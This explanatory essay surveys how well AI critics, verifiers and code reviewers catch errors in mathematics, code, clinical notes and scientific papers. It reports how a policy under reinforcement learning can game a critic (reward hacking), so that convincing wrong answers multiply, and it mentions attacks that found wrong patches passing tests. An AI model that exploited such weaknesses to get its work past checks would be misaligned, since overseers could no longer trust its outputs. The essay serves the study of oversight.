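# Do AI critics catch real errors outside mathematics, or do they reward convincing ones?

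## What an AI critic is and how its errors are counted

An AI critic is a model that assesses the work of another model or of a person. Suppose a language model answers a patient's question about whether two medicines are safe together, and a second model approves the answer. The approval makes the answer more likely to be right only if the second model approves a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the approval is no evidence that the answer is right, however well the second model argues for it.

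The word *critic* covers any model in this role. A *verifier* is a critic that gives a verdict or score on whether an answer is right. A *judge* scores overall quality or picks the better of two answers. Published usage is looser. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) applies its title phrase to any use of a large language model (LLM) to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against rules, criteria or preferences, and notes that the field has mostly left the term vague. A *formal checker* is a program whose verdict follows from fixed rules, so it is not a critic.

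### Why mathematics and code are the easier case

Some checks on mathematics and code don't depend on how persuasive the work sounds. Many mathematics problems come with a reference answer that a program can compare with a model's final line. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before. A programmer can run code against a suite of tests.

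These checkers have limits too. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers by rule. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected about 14% of the right answers, typically because the form differed, as when a model writes "3 hours" and the key has "180 minutes". Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests attached. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what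 the original problem meant.

Language-model verifiers make mistakes in mathematics too. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, one verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%.

Even so, a mathematician who distrusts such a verifier can usually find out whether it is right. A patient can't run a program to check a model's advice about two medicines, so the advice has to be checked by an expert or by another model, whose own errors may not have been counted.

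### What people use critics for

A critic can advise a person who then decides what to do, such as a programmer reading its comments on a patch or a doctor reading its warning about a prescription. A false warning takes up that person's attention. When the critic misses an error, the outcome is no worse than it would have been without the critic, unless the person looked less carefully because it raised nothing.

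A critic can also choose among answers. A model writes, say, sixteen answers to one question, the critic scores them all, and the system returns the top one to the user without anyone checking it. The critic succeeds if it scores a right answer above all the wrong ones, which is impossible if all sixteen are wrong.

Finally, a critic can supply the reward in training, so that its verdicts shape the model whose answers it will score next.

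That last use is reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe the common version in *Rate or Fate?*. In each round, the model in training, called the *policy*, writes a group of answers to the same question. The critic scores each answer, either with a single verdict or with a total over a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. The critic's score is the only check on whether the answers are true, so if some kind of wrong answer reliably scores well, training can make that kind more common. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises without the improvement its designers wanted it to measure.

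### False acceptances and false alarms

A critic makes a *false acceptance* when it passes something wrong and raises a *false alarm* when it faults something right. People who use critics to find errors usually report *precision*, the share of the critic's reported errors that are real, and *recall*, the share of the real errors that it finds. Judging a critic takes both measures. A critic that objects to everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only the error rate of the material. If a critic reports a single error and that error is real, it has perfect precision, however many others it misses.

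Two literatures use the phrase "false positive" in opposite senses. In most work on verifiers, the positive verdict is "correct", so Gupta and Joshi call it a false positive when a wrong answer earns the reward. In work on error detection, the positive finding is an error, so a false positive is a complaint about something that was fine. A paper's subject does not settle which sense it uses. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as graders of olympiad proofs, which is a verification task, but its false positives are correct proofs that the grader rejected and its false negatives are flawed proofs that the grader accepted. The meaning of "recall" varies in the same way. When Huang and colleagues report a recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, they mean the share of right answers that the checkers accepted, and the figure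 does not measure how many wrong answers they caught.

### A worked example

If a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and accepts 90% of the right ones (630) and 30% of the wrong ones (90), then 630 of the 720 accepted answers, or 87.5%, are right. Someone who acts only on accepted answers raises their accuracy from 70% to 87.5% but discards 70 right answers.

Now suppose the critic stays the same but the 300 wrong answers change. They are still wrong, but they contradict themselves less and read more like the right ones, so 90% of them pass. The critic now accepts 900 of the 1,000 answers.

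| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 90 | 270 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 72% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 87.5% | 70% |
| Recall: wrong answers caught | 70% | 10% |
| Precision: flagged answers that are wrong | 75% | 30% |
| Youden's index J | 0.6 | 0 |

The approval rate rises from 72% to 90%, but accuracy among the accepted answers drops to 70%, the same as without any critic. Someone who watches only the approval rate may well conclude that the answers have improved. The extra 180 accepted answers are all *convincing errors*, wrong answers that the critic, or a person relying on it, takes for right.

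The last row of the table is a measure that the statistician W. J. Youden suggested in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect critic has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict is unrelated to the truth, and below zero an approval is a reason to trust the answer less. The link to accuracy is exact. If p is the share of answers that were right to begin with and A is the share that the critic accepts, then accepted answers beat p by

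p × (1 − p) × J / A

which in the first column of the table is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.175, the 17.5 points between 70% and 87.5%. So filtering by the critic's approval raises accuracy when J is above zero, and only then.

Critics with the same J can make different errors. A critic that accepted 60% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones would also have J = 0.6. Everything it accepted would be right, but it would reject 280 of the 700 right answers. Whether that is better than the critic in the table depends on the use. The rejections may not matter if a system can generate more answers, but they would matter to a doctor who had to deal with 280 false alarms.

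Many papers instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The proof graders of Naik and colleagues ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes J roughly 0.53 to 0.75. For the MATH-500 verifier, J is about 0.50 if its two percentages are shares of the wrong and of the right answers. These figures are useful for comparison because they come from mathematics, where checking ought to work best.

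For training, the sign of J matters most. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of the reinforcement-learning loop, wrong answers die out when J is positive, drift in frequency when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. They also trained a small model on Python tasks while corrupting test verdicts at random, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This is reassuring about random mistakes, which the policy cannot learn to exploit. But a policy that can find the particular wrong answers a critic accepts will change J itself.

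### The same critic on different errors

The change in the worked example can happen without anyone trying to fool the critic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of fifteen models check answers from all fifteen without seeing a reference answer. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J against the stronger model is therefore at most 0.17, the value it would have if it accepted every right answer.

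The pattern also held for college-level knowledge questions and for reasoning in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case, to a tidy wrong conclusion. They support this with a count of surface errors, which fell as the answering models improved. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025. Newer verifiers are surely better, but so are newer answering models, and the finding concerns the relation between the two. Unlike in the worked example, a stronger model is right more often, so its users may be better off overall even as the critic contributes less and less.

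A critic therefore has no single false-acceptance rate. A *static test* measures the rate on a fixed set of answers that nobody produced to get the critic's approval, and the result applies to those answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats each wrong answer as having its own false-acceptance rate, with some answers nearly always passing. It concludes that predicting how well a critic will perform requires testing it on errors from the model it will check, rather than on synthetic errors or another model's errors.

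The same paper's setup shows why adding critics may improve accuracy less than expected. In the worked example, the odds that an answer is right start at 7 to 3, and the critic's approval multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, which gives 7 to 1. Approval from a second critic with the same rates and independent errors would triple the odds again, to 21 to 1, or 95.5% accuracy. If the second critic instead accepts exactly the answers the first one accepted, the 90 convincing errors remain and accuracy stays at 87.5%. Real pairs of critics presumably fall between these two cases, and two critics built on similar models are likely to miss many of the same errors.

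### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for critics relies on the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of this belief. The factual version is familiar from psychology, where people recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled. The computational version applies to problems such as finding the prime factors of a large number, which is hard, although multiplying them together to check is trivial. The aesthetic version is that a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write any. For long reasoning, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard argument that the writer of a solution has to discover a coherent chain of deductions from premises to conclusion, while a checker only has to examine the written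 steps.

The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides evidence for this. Three models marked each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics as correct or incorrect. Their marks agreed with those of human annotators more often than their steps were correct. This margin is informative because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct.

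In a test on facts, Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. Asked outright, it was right half the time. Shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, so J is 0.68. If two people disagreed about a score, one of them was right, and the model checked both claims, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither otherwise. That is a real advantage over asking outright, but it is easy to overstate. If only one claim in ten were false, a program that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time, while GPT 5.4 at these rates would be right about 81% of the time. Because J is positive, the model's approvals would still carry information, but its false alarms would outnumber the errors it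 caught.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that "verification is not universally easier than generation". According to the paper, a false claim is easy to catch when it breaks a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or conflicts with a formal specification, a cited source or a well-indexed fact. In much professional work, the critic has none of these to check against.

**The critic lacks the knowledge.** The advantage that Davidson and colleagues measured depends on how much the training data contain about a fact. With plenty of coverage, models can both produce the fact and check it. With somewhat less, they can only check it, and with very little, as for many old lottery draws, they can do neither. More reasoning effort did not help much. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept false statements as well as true ones. The team also taught small models an invented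 fact and then trained them on a replacement. The models gave the new answer when asked but still approved the old one as well. A medical critic with the same problem would approve outdated dosing advice along with the current advice.

Critics also raise false alarms when they don't know the right answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which removes most of the supposed advantage of checking. On hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

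**Some errors cannot be detected from the text alone.** *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, where such examinations are impossible. A critic with the transcript might notice the error, but a critic with only the note sees a plausible description of a normal examination and, however capable it is, cannot tell that the examination never took place.

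*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small evaluation of a chatbot that advises students on university policy, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, with access to the retrieved policy passages. Its average score for whether answers stuck to those passages was 1.67, close to the human raters' 1.63. Its average for correctness was 1.44, against 1.24 from the humans, and its agreement with them on the correctness of individual answers was only slightly better than chance.

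**Some errors are omissions**, which leave no false sentence for a critic to point to. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one copy containing a single flaw. The flaw was either a missing fact from the consultation or added or altered content. They then tested whether a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. This matters in practice because three published audits of AI scribes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in a separate study with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

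Something similar happens with proofs. Naik and colleagues show an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, filling a gap in a proof with its own justification and then accepting the proof. The model had enough mathematical ability to catch most errors, since it found all but 3 of 140 with a set of twelve more pointed prompts. However, those prompts also made it reject many correct proofs, up to 37.3% with the worst prompt.

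For clinical notes, rewording the question and taking votes among judges only changed how readily the judge flagged notes, whether complete or incomplete. It helped to list the facts established in the transcript and then ask whether each appears in the note, because this gave the judge specific things to look for. A single prompt with that procedure flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones. A slower version that checks the facts one at a time flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Youden's index is about 0.31 for the single prompt and 0.22 for the slower version. Approval from such a judge is therefore some evidence that a note is complete, although the judge still approves most incomplete notes.

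## Code review: models that look for bugs people missed

Tests can catch bugs in code, but chatbots usually don't include tests when asked for a short function, so someone has to read the function and look for bugs. OpenAI paid people to do this when it trained ChatGPT. In 2024 it published a study of whether a model could find more bugs than these reviewers did, and whether it could help them find more.

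### A forerunner: critiques of summaries

OpenAI had tried the idea on summaries two years earlier. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. Paid labellers then read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

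Labellers with the model's help listed about 50% more flaws. They might simply have believed whatever the model wrote, so the team also had labellers write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw and record what the flaw was. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The labeller who wrote each misleading summary also judged the other complaints about it, and 73% were valid when reviewers worked alone, compared with 71% when they had help. The model's help therefore raised recall with almost no loss of precision, at least on a task that people could do in about ten minutes.

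Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, the kind of flaw that the judges of clinical notes mostly overlooked. Some of the difference may be because this critic had to name a flaw in every summary, good or bad, and a person then threw out the poor suggestions.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the flaws it detects. They had the same models give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary was flawed. They then kept the summary the verdict favoured from each pair and measured the quality of those they kept. They repeated the selection using written critiques, counting a summary as poor if a person found the critique of it valid and severe. If the model could put into words everything behind its verdicts, the two methods should have done about equally well.

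On summaries, the verdicts did better than the critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. They also suggest that the model may recognise the style of labellers who tend to write bad summaries. On addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better. Still, a model that offers no good objection in its critique may nonetheless rate the work as flawed.

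### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their work on CriticGPT was the first large test of a critic trained to review code. They built it on GPT-4, so its scores are out of date. Their training method is still useful to study because any critic outside mathematics needs a way to reward good criticism when nobody has a list of the errors.

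OpenAI trained CriticGPT much as it trained ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's ratings. But people struggle to rate critiques, because they may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critique has missed a more serious problem. To address this, OpenAI deliberately inserted bugs into the code.

1. A contractor takes a ChatGPT answer that is mostly Python and edits a subtle bug into it. In one example, a function that should make *n* separate lists instead makes *n* references to one list, so a change to any of them changes them all.
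2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.
3. The same contractor compares three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains a nitpick or a made-up problem, and how good it is overall.
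4. A separate *reward model* learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The contractor knows where the bug is, which gives steps 3 and 4 a reliable reference. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did far worse in the team's automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

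### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found this throughout their project, and the models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones.

They built a search procedure to control the trade. A CriticGPT critique is a series of quotations from the code, each with a comment. The search makes the model start a new quotation even where it would otherwise have stopped. In the first of four rounds the model writes four drafts, and the reward model picks the best two. In each later round the model extends both surviving drafts in four different ways, and the reward model again picks two. That gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 drafts, and the program returns the one with the highest value of

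reward-model score + bonus × number of quotations

CriticGPT averaged about two comments per answer at the lowest setting of the bonus and about five at the highest. A higher bonus made the critiques more comprehensive but also produced more spurious claims. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT had favoured precision so much that it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. The team could adjust the balance between comprehensiveness and precision but did not know which balance would help human raters most.

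### The critic against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the reviewers, and contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

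Planted bugs resemble the ones CriticGPT trained on, so the fairer test uses bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Here contractors compared critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written them:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often contractors preferred the first (69% interval) |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a reviewer working alone | 62.8% (60.5 to 65.1) |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT against a reviewer working alone | 60.4% (58.0 to 62.8) |
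| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% (59.6 to 65.8) |

The two 63% results are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract cites the comparison with human reviewers, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), cites the comparison with ChatGPT.

Teams of reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many real ones, but their preference rate was no higher. Reviewers working alone invented the fewest bugs and ChatGPT the most, with CriticGPT in between. Reviewers on the teams mostly kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. For a given number of spurious claims, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's at any search setting. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless call the absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "still quite high".

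Planted bugs counted as real because a contractor had inserted them, and naturally occurring ones because an earlier rater had marked the answer down and described a clear fault. A contractor from the same pool then judged whether each critique mentioned the known bug. This is a fairly simple matching task, and contractors agreed with one another on it more than on anything else. Contractors also judged whether a critique's other complaints were real or invented, and agreed less on that. They sometimes didn't know the relevant libraries, so they may well have missed some of the more convincing inventions. One sample critique in the paper, of a short encryption program, makes several confident security complaints. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one is invented, but don't identify which.

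The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate on correct code, because every piece of code in both evaluation sets had a known bug. Without that rate, Youden's index can't be calculated. A person had already caught every naturally occurring bug in the sets, so these bugs are a poor sample of the ones people miss.

One small experiment did have a formal checker, a test suite for hard competition problems. The team gave contractors two solutions to each problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and twenty minutes to say which was which without running any code. Critiques from an early model, without the search procedure, made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team had generated a great many solutions to find wrong ones that were hard to spot, and one critique per solution was apparently not enough to offset that. The early critic was weak, but this was the only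 experiment in the paper where an outside measure could have shown people becoming more accurate.

### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues describe their most relevant test for work outside programming in a single paragraph. They ran CriticGPT, again without the search procedure, on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of the answers were to tasks other than coding. Whenever the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that a first had called flawless.

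The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, not of all the supposedly flawless answers, so it is close to a precision figure for serious problems. Some of the other 76% of flags may have been about minor but real faults. Recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the answers that CriticGPT did not flag.

The rise from 6% to 24% could have several causes. CriticGPT may have picked out the worse answers, and its critiques may have directed contractors to real faults they would otherwise have missed. Both would be successes. But contractors may also have accepted some wrong complaints, and OpenAI admits in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. The 2022 work on summaries could separate help from persuasion because it had hidden flaws with known descriptions, but there were no such descriptions for the supposedly flawless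 answers. It would have helped separate the two to have other contractors review the same flagged answers without the critiques, or to attach plausible but false critiques to sound answers.

The test shows that a critic trained mainly on Python bugs can raise objections to other kinds of answer that a contractor will accept as serious. The paper reports hundreds of such errors. It is harder to say how well this works outside code, because the 24% figure combines code with everything else. It is also unclear whether training on bugs produced this ability, because CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same underlying model and the paper gives no matching figure for ChatGPT when asked to find faults. Some evidence suggests that CriticGPT's ability is narrow even within code, where it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

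McAleese and colleagues wanted better critiques so that raters would give better feedback and ChatGPT would improve. They did not test whether ChatGPT improved. Doing so would have meant running the whole training process with and without the critic, which they describe as too expensive.

### Why a deployed reviewer stays quiet

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes the code reviewer that OpenAI went on to deploy. Maja Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT, which read one short answer at a time and which the post calls unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, examines *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared body of code), and it can search the rest of that code and run it. When the team gave a GPT-5 model this access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.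 Being able to run the code gives this critic some of the advantages of a formal checker.

The team chose to give up some recall for precision. They want each comment to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth posting when this is above zero, which happens when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

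Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a wrong comment wastes another 20. If a bug would later take up five hours, a comment about it is worth making when its chance of being right is above 30/320, or about 9%. For untidy code that would take up 15 minutes, the threshold is 30/35, or about 86%. On these numbers, the AI reviewer should report even a weak suspicion of a serious bug and should rarely comment on style.

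That seems to be a reason to want higher recall on serious bugs. But the formula treats each comment separately, so it doesn't account for how developers react to the comments as a whole. If most comments waste their time, they will stop reading them, including the correct ones, and the bugs that the AI reviewer finds will go into the product anyway. Trębacz and colleagues' main argument is that people bypass a noisy or slow defence, however good it is technically.

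In training, the team instead wants the critic that rewards a code-writing model to catch as many mistakes as possible, and accepts that it will be over-sensitive. This critic also has extra information about the task, so it does not need to guess what the developer wanted. The team warns against using one critic for both training and code review, partly because a model rewarded by an over-sensitive critic may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

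### Comments that developers act on

When the deployed reviewer comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. By October 2025 it was handling over 100,000 external pull requests a day. All of these are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and the 52.7% measures how often developers act on comments, not how often the comments are correct. A developer may ignore a real bug because it doesn't matter in that program, or accept a mistaken comment because doing so is easier than arguing, particularly when Codex writes the fix, as it often does.

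The team also reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix. That would be the right kind of evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the comments, but the post gives no numbers and no comparison group. The models writing the code were also improving, which could explain the drop.

Independent researchers have also mostly measured whether developers act on review comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares 16 AI review tools on GitHub with human reviewers by whether their comments lead to changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how often developers address 54,713 comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python repositories. Such studies can show whether developers find a tool useful, but a tool may do well on this measure without finding many bugs, since style comments are easy to act on. *3100 Opinions on Code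 Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a survey of earlier research, which found that reviews of pull requests written by AI agents focus on style over deeper concerns. It also reports that studies drawing on one shared dataset reach opposite conclusions about how readily developers accept agents' code, depending on which agents and repositories they include. The rate at which developers act on one tool's comments in one set of repositories therefore probably won't carry over to another.

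Models increasingly write the code that these tools review. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it may overlook the same problems in both roles. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, against 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this as the reviewer staying "similarly effective". When they tested the reviewer on known bugs with varying amounts of computation, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code. Its performance on model-written code also fell faster as they cut the computation. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models make errors that are harder for a verifier to catch, although the bugs in the two kinds of code may have differed in other ways.

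The known bugs all came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had then confirmed, so the test leaves out any bug that both the earlier model and the people missed. The reviewer makes no comment on 64% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how many of these contain serious bugs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Choosing precision over recall makes that mistake more dangerous, because a reviewer tuned this way also doesn't report bugs that it rates as merely possible.

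## Scientific papers: models that look for errors in manuscripts

A developer who doubts a comment on their code can often run the code to check. Most of a scientific paper can't be run, so a reader who doubts a complaint about a proof or a statistical test has to work through the argument again. Journals and conferences depend on volunteer *peer reviewers* to do this before publication, and the volunteers are struggling to keep up. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) estimates that the 19,814 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, required about 80,000 reviews.

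### Checking the complaints or planting the errors

Researchers have two main ways to test a model that looks for errors in papers. They can run it on published papers and ask experts to check everything it flags, which measures precision. This doesn't show how many errors the model missed, because the experts don't search the rest of the paper. Researchers can also plant errors in a paper and count how many the model finds, which measures recall. But a complaint about an unaltered passage could be a false alarm or could point to a real mistake in the original paper, so precision stays unknown. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones scientists really make. Neither test gives Youden's index, which needs a count of the sound items that the model left alone, and there is no natural way to count those in a paper.

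*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on errors that scientists had acknowledged in their own papers, rather than planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 such errors from 83 papers in ten fields. In spring 2025, the best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one on the list. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1%.

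The 6.1% figure is probably too low. Son and colleagues counted every complaint that wasn't on their list of errors as a false alarm. They defend this with case studies in which real but unlisted errors seemed very unlikely, but later work suggests that published papers contain many small mistakes that nobody has acknowledged.

### What experts confirmed in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One call to the model reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. A second call rechecks each item, discards those it considers false alarms, and marks a mistake as "substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The instructions rule out comments on novelty, experimental design and writing quality. This restriction presumably improves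 precision, and it makes precision easier to measure, because experts can settle whether a formula is wrong more easily than whether an experiment was well chosen.

The team ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, where it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. They then examined all 316 mistakes it had flagged in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. However, they had built the checker themselves, and they drew the sample only from papers in which it had flagged a substantive mistake, which make up 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Precision on an ordinary paper could be different.

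Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive and the checker had marked 76 that way, with 62 in common. About one in four of the 316 flags therefore pointed to a substantive mistake. Some of these mistakes were serious. A proof in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control relied on a ratio of probability densities that does not exist for the kind of policy it considered, and the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

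Many of the false alarms had mundane causes and would take an author seconds to dismiss. In one case, the PDF-to-text software had dropped a square root, so the checker received a correct rate of 1/√n as 1/n. In another, the paper used Z for a quantity usually written as p, and the checker flagged this even though the paper had defined Z precisely.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It found 66.7% of the mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. With only 90 mistakes divided among four types, these differences are too small to rely on.

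The two rates push the average of 4.66 in opposite directions, because about one flag in six is false and about two real mistakes in five go unflagged. If both rates held across all 2,500 papers, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This is only a rough guide, since neither rate comes from a random sample of papers.

The checker also proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of those corrections (75.8%) to be right. An author who accepted all 207 would have left 50 passages wrong or only partly fixed while believing they were correct.

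### Planted errors in other fields

Machine-learning papers are a narrow sample of science. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields ranging from econometrics to genomics. A program picked out candidate passages, one model rewrote some of them to contain an error, and a second model discarded changes that looked like typos or weren't errors. A review counted as finding an error if it quoted the altered passage and the model that wrote the errors judged that the review's explanation matched the error.

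The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. Using GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 received the whole paper in one prompt. Two other systems, coarse and Reviewer3, did worse than most of the single prompts, probably because they report only their five to ten highest-ranked issues.

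OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of small edits to equations, such as a flipped sign. Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, had found mathematics the easiest category. The two teams defined their categories and created their errors differently. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their models without extended reasoning, which may matter more for equations than for prose. They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. The doubtful ones were concentrated among numerical edits and empirical claims. They add that models may tend to notice errors written by a model, in which case the 71.6% figure would overstate recall on the errors that experts care about most.

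For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 types of error. The models found nearly all the errors in his first attempt, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the final errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Because Litvak chose how subtle to make the errors, these scores are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many errors a system would find in a new paper.

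A model decided which complaints matched which of the 100 planted errors. Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little. He also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised 512 findings across the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The remaining findings, roughly 440, could be real faults in the original papers, trivial complaints or inventions. Systems that caught more errors generally raised more findings, the same trade-off that OpenAI had met with CriticGPT, but GPT-5.5 without reasoning raised more findings (704) and caught fewer errors (66).

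Alharbi's results look much worse, mainly because he tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. He inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR submissions, each detectable from evidence elsewhere in the manuscript. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures. Stronger models would surely do better with either prompt, but the gap between the prompts may remain, since a model asked for a review may not look for errors as hard as it can.

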